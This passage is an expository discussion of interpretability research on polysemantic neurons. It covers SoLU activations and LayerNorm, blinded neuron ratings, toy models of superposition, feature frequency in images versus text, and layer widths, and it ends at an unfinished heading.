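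But SoLU would also hurt performance in a layer with perfectly clean neurons. In the first row of the table, the two strong neurons might represent two separate features, and each still loses half its strength because the other is present. So we can't infer how much superposition there was from the drop in performance alone.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU because they thought it might fix problems with the size of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Adding it recovered almost all of the lost performance. They trained models from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The difference in loss was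 usually at most 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3.

The two kinds of model also did about equally well on seven other tests, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary models at trivia. Training was less than 1% slower with SoLU. Elhage and colleagues had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so it may be able to do slightly better than these results.

But LayerNorm can also bring back the features that SoLU suppressed. The following calculation, which is not from the SoLU paper, compares a feature along one neuron's axis with a weaker one shared by two neurons. It leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

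| | One neuron | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. LayerNorm then gives both a length of exactly 2, because it gives every vector the same length unless all its entries are equal. A researcher who records activations before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, would see two weak neurons that hardly seem worth explaining, but the rest of the network receives a signal from them as strong as the one from the clean neuron.

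LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's denominator, since that is one number for the whole layer and LayerNorm ignores the overall size of a vector. Therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x e^x),

where LN stands for LayerNorm. A model trained with x e^x in place of SoLU would behave identically, and only the activations recorded before the LayerNorm would differ. The incentive for features to align with neurons must then come from the steepness of x e^x together with the normalization. A neuron with an input of 4 outputs about 80 times as much as one with an input of 1, compared with about 5 times under GELU.

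### Rating 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The two models in each pair differed only in the activation function and the extra LayerNorm. They drew 60 random neurons from each of the ten models and another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

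Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron they usually saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with tokens shaded red according to how strongly the neuron fired on them. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

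| Size of model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain of about 25 percentage points in the four smaller sizes is too large and consistent to be chance. The difference at 64 layers is less certain. With 60 neurons from each model, a difference of about 25 interpretable neurons against 20 could easily happen by luck. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters can't work out in a minute or two, and the neurons in the largest model did seem more sophisticated to the researchers. Alternatively, something about training very deep models may weaken the effect of SoLU.

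The model with LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. So some of the benefit may come from LayerNorm alone, although this result is also based on only 60 neurons.

The raters disagreed mainly about ordinary neurons. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, but two marked about 40% of ordinary neurons and the third about 20%. In a later discussion, the third rater seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore weak activations. The benefit of SoLU might therefore be larger under a stricter definition, though Elhage and colleagues were wary of concluding much from one person's ratings. The disagreement also matters for the comparison with InceptionV1, because the 35% figure for ordinary transformers would have been quite different with other raters.

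Raters short of time may miss a simple rule. They may also accept a rule that is too broad, because they saw only snippets in which the neuron fired. If a neuron seems to respond to music but ignores most texts about music, raters couldn't tell from those snippets.

### The neurons that turned up

Elhage and colleagues also looked through the SoLU models informally. They didn't do the same for the ordinary models, but said that before SoLU they had been unable to find most of the neurons they describe.

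In the one-layer model, researchers could check what a neuron did as well as what activated it. Leaving aside the LayerNorm, such a neuron can only raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens, and its output weights show which ones. One neuron fires on text in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, often inside web addresses. Its weights make random mixtures of upper- and lower-case letters more likely and common English words less likely. Others respond to text in capitals, or to a number followed by a comma, as in the middle of a large number.

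In larger models, the early layers seem to turn tokens into more meaningful units. One neuron fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", so it responds to the word "Trending". Three others respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none responds to the English word. Others distinguish between "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web pages.

SoLU seemed to help most in these early layers. Gurnee and colleagues later found the most mixed neurons in the early layers of Pythia, and some of these looked very specific in their strongest examples. Elhage and colleagues mostly looked at strong examples, so some of their early neurons may be less specific than they appeared.

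Neurons in the middle layers represent more abstract things. One fires on numbers, whether digits or words, but only when they count people. Another seems to help with reading tables drawn in plain text. In the last layers, neurons convert words back into tokens. One fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as a step towards writing "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", to write "nappies".

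Two patterns resemble what the Circuits group had found in InceptionV1. Many early neurons respond to a particular token in a particular language, so they form a family that varies by token and language, just as curve detectors form a family that varies by orientation. Also, a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one, as when a neuron for hexadecimal numbers was replaced by separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. Elhage and colleagues studied these neurons much less closely than Cammarata and colleagues studied the curve detectors, and said they wouldn't defend most of their interpretations with much confidence.

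### What the weak activations carry

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features in the first tier line up with single neurons and dominate the activations when present. Those in the second are spread over many neurons, and SoLU shrinks them, but LayerNorm enlarges them again when no first-tier feature is active.

To look for the second tier, the researchers collected examples from across each neuron's range of activation, both before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples were unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it. They then looked more carefully at one neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. One author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common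 after the LayerNorm, mainly among the weak activations.

This fits the idea of hidden features better than the performance figures do, because unrelated content appears where the hypothesis predicts it. But it concerns a single neuron, and the author who sorted the examples knew which were which. Elhage and colleagues warned that the result might be biased, although they thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

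Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for smearing in a one-layer SoLU model at a hackathon. They first searched for neurons that were barely active before the LayerNorm but had a large effect on the prediction. To do this, they removed the weakest 10% of activations and measured the change in loss. They also looked for tokens on which the MLP layer as a whole mattered although no single neuron stood out, and checked whether LayerNorm enlarged the activations more there than elsewhere. Neither search found evidence of smearing.

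This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers wrote the paper quickly, warn that it may contain errors, and consider the question open. The first search could also easily miss a feature spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, since no single neuron would matter much.

Hidden features would make SoLU risky for anyone using it to understand a model. A researcher could explain every strong activation in a layer and wrongly conclude that the layer represented nothing else. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this risk and suspected that the hidden features might be harder to study than features in an ordinary model. They still thought SoLU was worthwhile because it let them understand many neurons they couldn't understand before.

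### Second thoughts about the ratings

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped this would reliably indicate whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations.

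The objection applies more strongly to SoLU than to an ordinary activation function, because SoLU was built to make the largest activations cleaner and the rest smaller. A test based only on the largest activations would therefore favour SoLU, even if the layer as a whole were as mixed as before.

The ratings still show that changing the activation function, with some help from LayerNorm, can make many more transformer neurons look interpretable at a quick glance. The training text and the rest of the network were the same, so the text can't account for the difference. The ratings are also relevant to InceptionV1's reputation for interpretable neurons, which rests largely on similar quick judgements.

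The experiment doesn't show that the activation function explains the gap between the two kinds of network. InceptionV1's neurons don't compete through a softmax, and the experiment didn't include a transformer with ReLU, so we can't infer how many neurons would look interpretable if ReLU replaced GELU. The small ReLU model that Bricken and colleagues studied suggests that the improvement wouldn't be dramatic.

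The performance results matter more for explaining why neurons are mixed. SoLU models got worse when the function suppressed spread-out activity, and recovered when LayerNorm could restore it. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence for superposition over its rivals, though only circumstantial. LayerNorm also evens out the size of the activations, which reduces SoLU's penalty on clean neurons firing together and could also explain the recovery. In the earlier example of (4, 1, 4, 1), the gap between a strong neuron and a weak one is 1.9 after SoLU, half the gap when one neuron fires alone. After LayerNorm it is 2.0, compared with 2.3 for a neuron firing alone. A model trained with LayerNorm and a softmax, but somehow unable to use weak activations, would distinguish between the two explanations.

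### Who has used SoLU models since

Other researchers have used SoLU models mostly because they are convenient to study. No other group seems to have published a replication of the blinded ratings. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, compiled a tracker of open problems in interpretability. One part of it, *Studying Learned Features in Language Models*, lists comparing GELU and SoLU neurons as an exercise. Nanda also trained and released small SoLU and GELU models, so the exercise doesn't require the resources of a large company.

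Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used a SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their program takes the 20 snippets that activate a neuron most and uses ten of them to build a graph of which tokens make the neuron fire and which earlier tokens must be present. They tested how well the graph predicted the neuron's firing in the other ten snippets, counting only activations above half the neuron's maximum. The average F1 score was 0.68 in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.37 in the last.

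Foote and colleagues think later neurons respond to more abstract things, which a graph of specific tokens can't capture well, so the falling score may not mean that later neurons are more mixed. But they did find a clearly mixed neuron, whose graph had separate parts for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". SoLU had evidently not eliminated mixed neurons, even among strong activations.

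Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model to keep the problem of mixed neurons small, and didn't run the program on a GELU model for comparison. They say that the program also works with more common activation functions, although they expected it to capture neurons less fully there. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, therefore overstates the method's limits when it says the method works only for SoLU models, which are uncommon.

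In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the residual streams of Nanda's SoLU and GELU models. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a single linear layer, and trained only that layer. If the first model's vectors contain the information the second model's later layers use, the joined model should predict text almost as well as the originals.

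In both the three-layer and four-layer models that Brown and colleagues joined with a linear layer, early SoLU layers followed by late GELU layers did worse than the reverse at every joint they tried. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GELU model to itself, so the linear layer wasn't simply harder to train on SoLU vectors. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent. If so, LayerNorm restores performance on whole texts without restoring everything that SoLU suppressed. The largest model had only 13 million parameters, and they caution that bigger ones might behave differently.

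An informal forum post, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, tried 26 activation functions in the small artificial network that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition. SoLU enforced sparsity, tanh eliminated superposition, and the sigmoid spread it over many more neurons. So the choice of activation function affects how features share neurons even in a network that doesn't process language.

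### Making the weak activations exactly zero

The suspected fault in SoLU is that it shrinks weak activations but never makes them zero, so LayerNorm can enlarge them again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that constraining one layer may not remove a network's incentive to compress information, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse weights.

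Another option is to constrain the MLP layer more strictly. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) criticises SoLU for not guaranteeing clean neurons. It describes a language model whose MLP layers apply ReLU, keep only the K largest activations and set the rest to exactly zero, so weak activity in the other neurons cannot reach the next layer. The formula for these layers has no normalization after the activation function. The main model, trained on TinyStories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer can be active on a token.

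An automated test scored 100 random neurons from each model. The language model GPT-4o mini read the contexts in which a neuron fired most and described what they had in common. Using only this description, it then predicted whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new examples. The neuron did fire on ten of them, and these were sampled so that stronger activations were more likely to be chosen.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy |
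|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting text | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. Width alone raised the score slightly, so most of the gain came from limiting how many neurons can fire. Korznikov and colleagues also manually inspected 20 random neurons from the sparse model, at several levels of activation, and found a specific concept for each. One responds to words for planning, such as "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story.

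The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one to predict text equally well. In SoLU models, LayerNorm may have hidden this kind of drawback. The drawback is modest compared with that of weight-sparse models, but the result comes from a very small model and very simple text.

The result seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, who found mixed neurons even when only one neuron could fire at a time. The group had thought that models with clean neurons would be useful for research even if they predicted text badly, but gave up on designing them after those experiments. They turned to sparse autoencoders, partly because these are trained to minimise squared error, which doesn't reward mixed units as next-token prediction can.

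The two findings may be compatible if neurons take on extra meanings mainly when a layer has too few neurons. Children's stories in simple English contain far fewer distinct things than the Pile does, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be nearly enough to represent them. Korznikov and colleagues say that their model's neurons mostly capture surface patterns of language, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, and that a model this small can't represent much world knowledge or abstract reasoning.

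## How often features occur in images and in text

Changing the activation function can make neurons look cleaner, but it doesn't explain why training mixes features. One proposed reason is how often features occur in the data. Edges and curves appear in almost every photograph, while a particular person, phrase or technical term appears in very few passages of text. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a network can store several in the same neurons with little loss. If text has more rare features worth representing than photographs do, a language model should have more mixed neurons than an image classifier, even with the same activation function.

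In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested part of this argument, the link between rarity and superposition. Their basic model is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

The model receives a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. It multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

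x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. Multiplying the shorter list by the transposed matrix Wᵀ measures it along each of those directions, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to reduce each feature's squared error, weighted by its importance. The features are artificial, so the experimenters know exactly which features there are, unlike in a real network. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

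Suppose there are two equally important features and only one dimension to store them in. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. Elhage and colleagues worked out the losses for such cases, but the calculation here is not taken from their paper.

The model could store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). It then recovers that feature perfectly, and the best it can do for the second is to guess its mean, p/2. The expected error is the second feature's variance,

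p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it could store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no constants. The one stored number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because the false reading for the absent feature is negative and ReLU removes it. If both are present, the output for the stronger one is too low by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker one is zero. The squared errors add up to 2 min(x₁, x₂)², which averages 1/3. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected error is

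p²/3.

The two costs are equal at p = 4/7. Below that, storing both is better.

| p | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both | Relative importance of the second feature at which sharing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.057 to 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.005 to 198 |

As features become rarer, the loss from ignoring one falls in proportion to p, but the loss from sharing falls in proportion to p². At p = 0.01, sharing causes about 100 times less loss than ignoring a feature. The last column covers two features of unequal importance. At p = 0.5, the model should drop a feature that matters half as much as the other, but at p = 0.01 it should store one that matters only 1% as much.

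These results depend on the ReLU. Without it, the outputs would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and storing both features would give a loss of 2p/3, which is more than the loss from ignoring one feature at any value of p.

These figures compare only a few settings of the weights, so a trained model might not switch at exactly 4/7. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the model exactly, without the constants. The best weights were often close to the simple arrangements but not identical to them. When both features were common and important, he also found a solution in which the two point in almost the same direction and the model confuses them.

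### More features and less room

The same thing happens in larger versions. Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, the models stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

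In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of equally important features, each present 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them occurred. When they made it more common, the other four moved away from it, which left it more room. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. When it became rare enough, the model stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. So a rare feature may not be represented at all, rather than sharing space with others.

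The number of features that can share a space is also limited. A space can have many nearly perpendicular directions, but a model that stores more features also has more of them present at once. Elhage and colleagues studied this limit using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They found that the number of dimensions needed to store n features, each present with probability p, grows at least in proportion to n p ln(1/p). Leaving out an unknown constant, that allows about 4 features per dimension at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001.

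### Importance and kurtosis

Frequency and importance together decide which features share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put this in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has ½, and each of three features at 120 degrees in a plane has ⅔. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

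Training should therefore give capacity to whichever feature lets it reduce the loss most, until a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Very important features reach a capacity of 1 and get a dimension to themselves, unimportant features stay at 0, and those in between share dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues calculated exactly when features share dimensions in a model that squares its neurons' inputs. The result depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution. If λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension and k is the kurtosis, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions, and the model keeps the most important features and ignores the rest.

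Rare features have high kurtosis. For a feature that is present with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p. At p = 0.1, features share if they are up to 8.5 times less important than the threshold, and at p = 0.01, up to 90 times less. A property such as brightness, which every image has to some degree, probably has much lower kurtosis than the presence of a dog's ear.

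Frequency may not be why InceptionV1 has curve neurons. Neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes take input from them, so a mistake about a curve would affect much of what the network does later. Curves might have their own neurons because they are important, in which case the network would have curve neurons even if curves were rarer.

The theory also predicts that networks ignore features that don't matter to their task. Photographs contain rare things too, such as the face of a particular person, but a classifier with 1,000 categories gains almost nothing by recognising them. A language model can use a rare name to predict what comes next. Language models may therefore represent more rare things because doing so improves their predictions, whether or not text contains more of them than photographs do.

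### A network with forty neurons

None of these results are directly about neurons, because the basic toy model has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the ReLU. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The networks had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no features shared neurons. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it.

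| How often each feature is present | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | one feature each |
| 10% | mostly one, with a few neurons slightly mixed |
| 3% | a small number of neurons highly mixed |
| 1% | more neurons mixed |
| 0.3% | mixed neurons respond to still more features |
| 0.1% | all neurons highly mixed |

The networks differed only in how often features occurred, so rarity caused the mixing here. But within each network, all features were equally rare and differed only in importance, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a layer has both common and rare features. As features became rarer, the last neurons to start mixing them mostly represented the most important ones.

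In the two-feature model, if one feature is present with probability p and the other with probability q, storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of pq/3. Suppose a common feature is present half the time and a rare one in 1 case in 1,000. Storing both gives a loss of about 0.00017, half the loss from ignoring the rare feature. This suggests that a rare feature could be stored on top of a common one, and someone who looked only at the common feature's usual activations would not notice. Cammarata and colleagues could not rule out this kind of rare second function for the curve neurons.

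The mixed neurons in the absolute-value networks also resembled those in language models. Many had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature and their weak ones from a mixture. In some cases the network used uneven weights to limit interference with the main feature. For example, a neuron might take in the main feature with a weight of 2 and pass it on with a weight of ½, but take in a second feature with a weight of ½ and pass it on with a weight of 2. The second feature then barely interferes with the first, but the first interferes with the second at 2 × 2 = 4 times its own strength. Another neuron suppresses this false signal, and the final ReLU removes what is left. Toy models can reproduce the strong, clean activations and weak, mixed ones that researchers later measured in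 SoLU and Gemma models.

### Counting by position

To apply the explanation to InceptionV1, we need to count how often features occur at each position in an image, because a convolutional layer has a separate list of activations for each position on its grid. Two features interfere only if they are present at the same position. Almost every photograph contains a curve, but Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, just as most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

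The difference in how often features occur in images and in text is smaller when counted by position. A feature that occurs at exactly one position on a 28 by 28 grid in every photograph is present at 0.13% of positions. Arabic script makes up the same share of the tokens in the Pile, and its feature was almost invisible in the individual neurons of the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

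Curve neuron 379 fires on 11% of image patches, counting its weak activations. In the absolute-value networks, features present 10% of the time produced mostly clean neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. These examples fit the explanation, but they compare a common image feature with rare text features. Text also has very common features, such as whether a word is a verb, and images have rare ones.

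### Depth in image networks

If rarity causes mixing, neurons in an image network should become more mixed with depth, because later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of mixed neurons in InceptionV1 does increase with depth, although they give no figures. They already knew this when they wrote the paper, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction tested afterwards.

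Later work found a similar trend in ResNet-50, another convolutional network. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, collected the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each channel and used CLIP to turn them into vectors. They sorted the vectors into two to five groups and scored each channel on how well separated the groups were, how closely they matched ImageNet-style category labels, and how clearly each group fitted one description from a fixed list. Their polysemanticity index is the product of the three scores after an adjustment for chance.

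The median channel in the network's fourth stage scored higher than three quarters of the channels in its third. To check that the groups mattered to the network, they pasted patches into images for ten high-scoring channels. A patch from the same group as the original raised the channel's activation, while a patch from the channel's other group lowered it.

The index may score later layers higher for reasons unrelated to mixing. The third stage's top channels responded to features such as fur, stripes and latticework, which appear in many categories. A channel that responded to these features would get a low score for matching category labels regardless of how much it mixed them. The fourth stage responded to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings, which match categories much better.

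To adjust for how well separated the groups would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotated all the vectors at random, but a rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged and so can't break up any groups. The ranking of channels was also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, it correlated only 0.42 with the original. Because of these flaws, and because the measurements cover only two stages of one network, they add only a little to the evidence from InceptionV1.

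InceptionV1's grid also shrinks with depth, from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7 in the last modules, and each position takes in more of the image. A dog that fills a quarter of the photograph occupies about a quarter of the positions on either grid, but a small object, such as an eye, can affect a much larger share of the positions on the smaller one. Some features may therefore occur at a larger share of positions in later layers. Nobody seems to have checked whether the features that share InceptionV1's late neurons are the rare ones.

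### The word "die" and the first layers of language models

In transformers, the first MLP layer seems to have the least interpretable neurons. Elhage and colleagues say that in their experience these neurons are often extremely polysemantic, and they suggest that the layer works out which of several meanings a token has. The token "die" is a verb in English, but it means "the" in German and Afrikaans, and usually "that" or "who" in Dutch. If the layer has a separate feature for the token in each language, those features will be very rare. If, for illustration, a token makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens of text in some language, and that language makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens of the training data, the feature for that token in that language is present once in a million tokens. The features also never occur together, since each token of "die" belongs to only one language, and Elhage and colleagues found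 that toy models tend to let features interfere when they don't occur together.

This would explain why depth has opposite effects in the two kinds of network. Image networks detect edges first, which are common, and rarer objects later. Language models first represent combinations of particular tokens, which are rare, and later represent languages and topics, which can last for hundreds of tokens. Sparse probing of Pythia found the most mixed neurons in the early layers and cleaner ones, such as the French neuron, in the middle layers. The word-pair test on newer models also fits this explanation, since no neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B responded most strongly to the pair it best detected.

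But a neuron that fires for "die" in several languages may just be detecting the token. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated this with English words that have more than one meaning, such as "bank". They measured how similar a layer's neuron activations were for the same word with two different meanings, and for two different words with the same meaning. In nine transformers with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words.

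Word form had its largest advantage over meaning in the early layers of GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa measured this advantage as a fraction of the range from unrelated words to the same word used in the same sense, and it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. They also picked out the neurons that fired most reliably for a particular word whatever its meaning. About two thirds of these neurons showed almost no difference between senses, and only 0.1% strongly distinguished them. If a neuron fires for "bank" in either sense, listing "riverbank" and "money" as two of its meanings counts one feature twice.

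This probably explains only a modest part of the difference. When researchers corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for word form, they reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound. Word form can't explain the neuron in Pythia that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which share no words.

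### Frequencies that nobody has measured

The explanation depends on how often features occur in photographs and in text, but nobody has measured this for either. Elhage and colleagues list it as an open problem and suggest inferring the frequencies from models of different sizes. Later studies have mostly assumed a distribution. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives the i-th most common of 1,000 artificial features a frequency proportional to 1/i, and finds that models mostly represent the common ones. It also finds that changing weight decay, a training setting that penalises or encourages large weights, changes the amount of superposition on the same data. Two real networks could therefore differ in superposition because they were trained differently.

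The frequency of features is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a feature. "Text in French" is common and "a French word for a kitchen utensil" is rare, but both are reasonable features. Image features also become rarer when defined more narrowly, for example as "curve of radius 60 pixels facing up and to the left" instead of "curve". Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature, as something a large enough network reliably dedicates a neuron to, doesn't help here because we can use it to identify features only after training such a network.

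Some fairly rare language features get their own neurons. Pythia has neurons for the programming language Go and for documents from the US patent office, although neither makes up much of its training text. Curves are common in images, yet a sparse autoencoder found curve features in InceptionV1 that had no neuron of their own. Frequency alone therefore can't predict which features get their own neurons. The theory allows for these exceptions because a feature's importance also matters, but nobody has measured importance either. If we can always attribute an exception to importance, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

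Elhage and colleagues thought superposition and the coexistence of clean and mixed neurons would probably generalize to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry. The features in most of their experiments were independent, while real ones, such as fur and ears, tend to appear together. They also trained some small models on features that occur together, but said they were far from a full theory of how networks arrange features that are linked or differ in frequency and importance. Superposition itself is still unproven in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that observing mixed neurons doesn't establish it, and that the methods used to find hidden features can produce interpretable results where there is no superposition.

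### Rare features with clean neurons

When features occur rarely, mixing several in one neuron adds little to a network's loss, but the network doesn't always need to mix them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was present in 1 of every 64 inputs. Depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, some networks had mostly mixed neurons and others had mostly clean ones that responded to a single feature. Their losses were the same. In the cleanest network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one clean neuron each.

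They could also steer training towards clean neurons by giving each neuron a strongly negative starting constant, which kept it inactive unless its input was large. Networks started this way developed many clean neurons at every learning rate tested. The method also worked when some features were much rarer than others, and with GELU, although GELU needed a more careful choice of starting value.

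In these networks, frequency had nearly the opposite effect to the one in the absolute-value experiment. Neurons became more mixed as feature frequency rose above about 3%, and when a typical input contained 128 features, almost no neurons were clean. Jermyn and colleagues explain that 64 numbers can't carry enough information to separate that many features. Common features didn't cause this problem in the absolute-value experiment because the network received each feature separately. A transformer's MLP layer is more like Jermyn and colleagues' networks, because its input comes from a residual stream that is narrower than the layer and probably holds many features in superposition.

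Jermyn and colleagues' networks had twice as many neurons as features. When they reduced the number of neurons to between 256 and 512, the cleaner networks did slightly worse than the mixed ones, so training could improve performance by mixing features. But *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports mixed neurons even in small networks with fewer features than neurons. It suggests this happens because there are many more ways to do a computation with overlapping groups of neurons than with separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one.

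## Layer width against the number of concepts

Transformers may have too few neurons to give each concept its own. A layer can do this if it has at least as many neurons as concepts to represent. InceptionV1, which sorts images into 1,000 categories, presumably needs fewer concepts than a language model, so it may have more neurons per concept.

Layer widths are public, but the number of concepts is much harder to establish. Experiments on small networks also cast doubt on the assumption that a layer with enough neurons will separate concepts.

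### Neurons per layer

The figures for InceptionV1 are the channels of each joined layer in the design that Szegedy and colleagues published.

| Network | Layers | Neurons in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | first three convolutional layers | 64, 64, 192 |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a and mixed3b | 256, 480 |
| InceptionV1 | mixed4a to mixed4e | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| InceptionV1 | mixed5a and mixed5b | 832, 1,024 |
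| GPT-2 small | every MLP layer | 3,072 |
| Gemma 3 4B | every MLP layer | 10,240 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | every MLP layer | 92,224, of which 7,744 work on any one token |

A layer of GPT-2 small is three times as wide as InceptionV1's widest layer and six times as wide as most of its middle layers. The InceptionV1 layers in the table have 5,808 neurons in total, fewer than two layers of GPT-2 small. Since the transformers have more neurons, InceptionV1 can have an advantage only in neurons per concept. A layer of GPT-2 small has fewer neurons per concept than mixed4b only if it represents more than six times as many concepts. A layer of Gemma 3 4B would have to represent more than 20 times as many.

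Neither vocabulary size nor the number of image categories is a good measure of how many concepts a layer represents. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about 16 for every neuron in a layer, and that leaves out phrases, topics and languages. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 categories, enough for one neuron per category, yet Elhage and colleagues reported that the share of mixed neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth. Recognising a dog breed may depend on several features, such as ear shape and fur colour, and each of these can also help with other breeds.

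### How to count concepts

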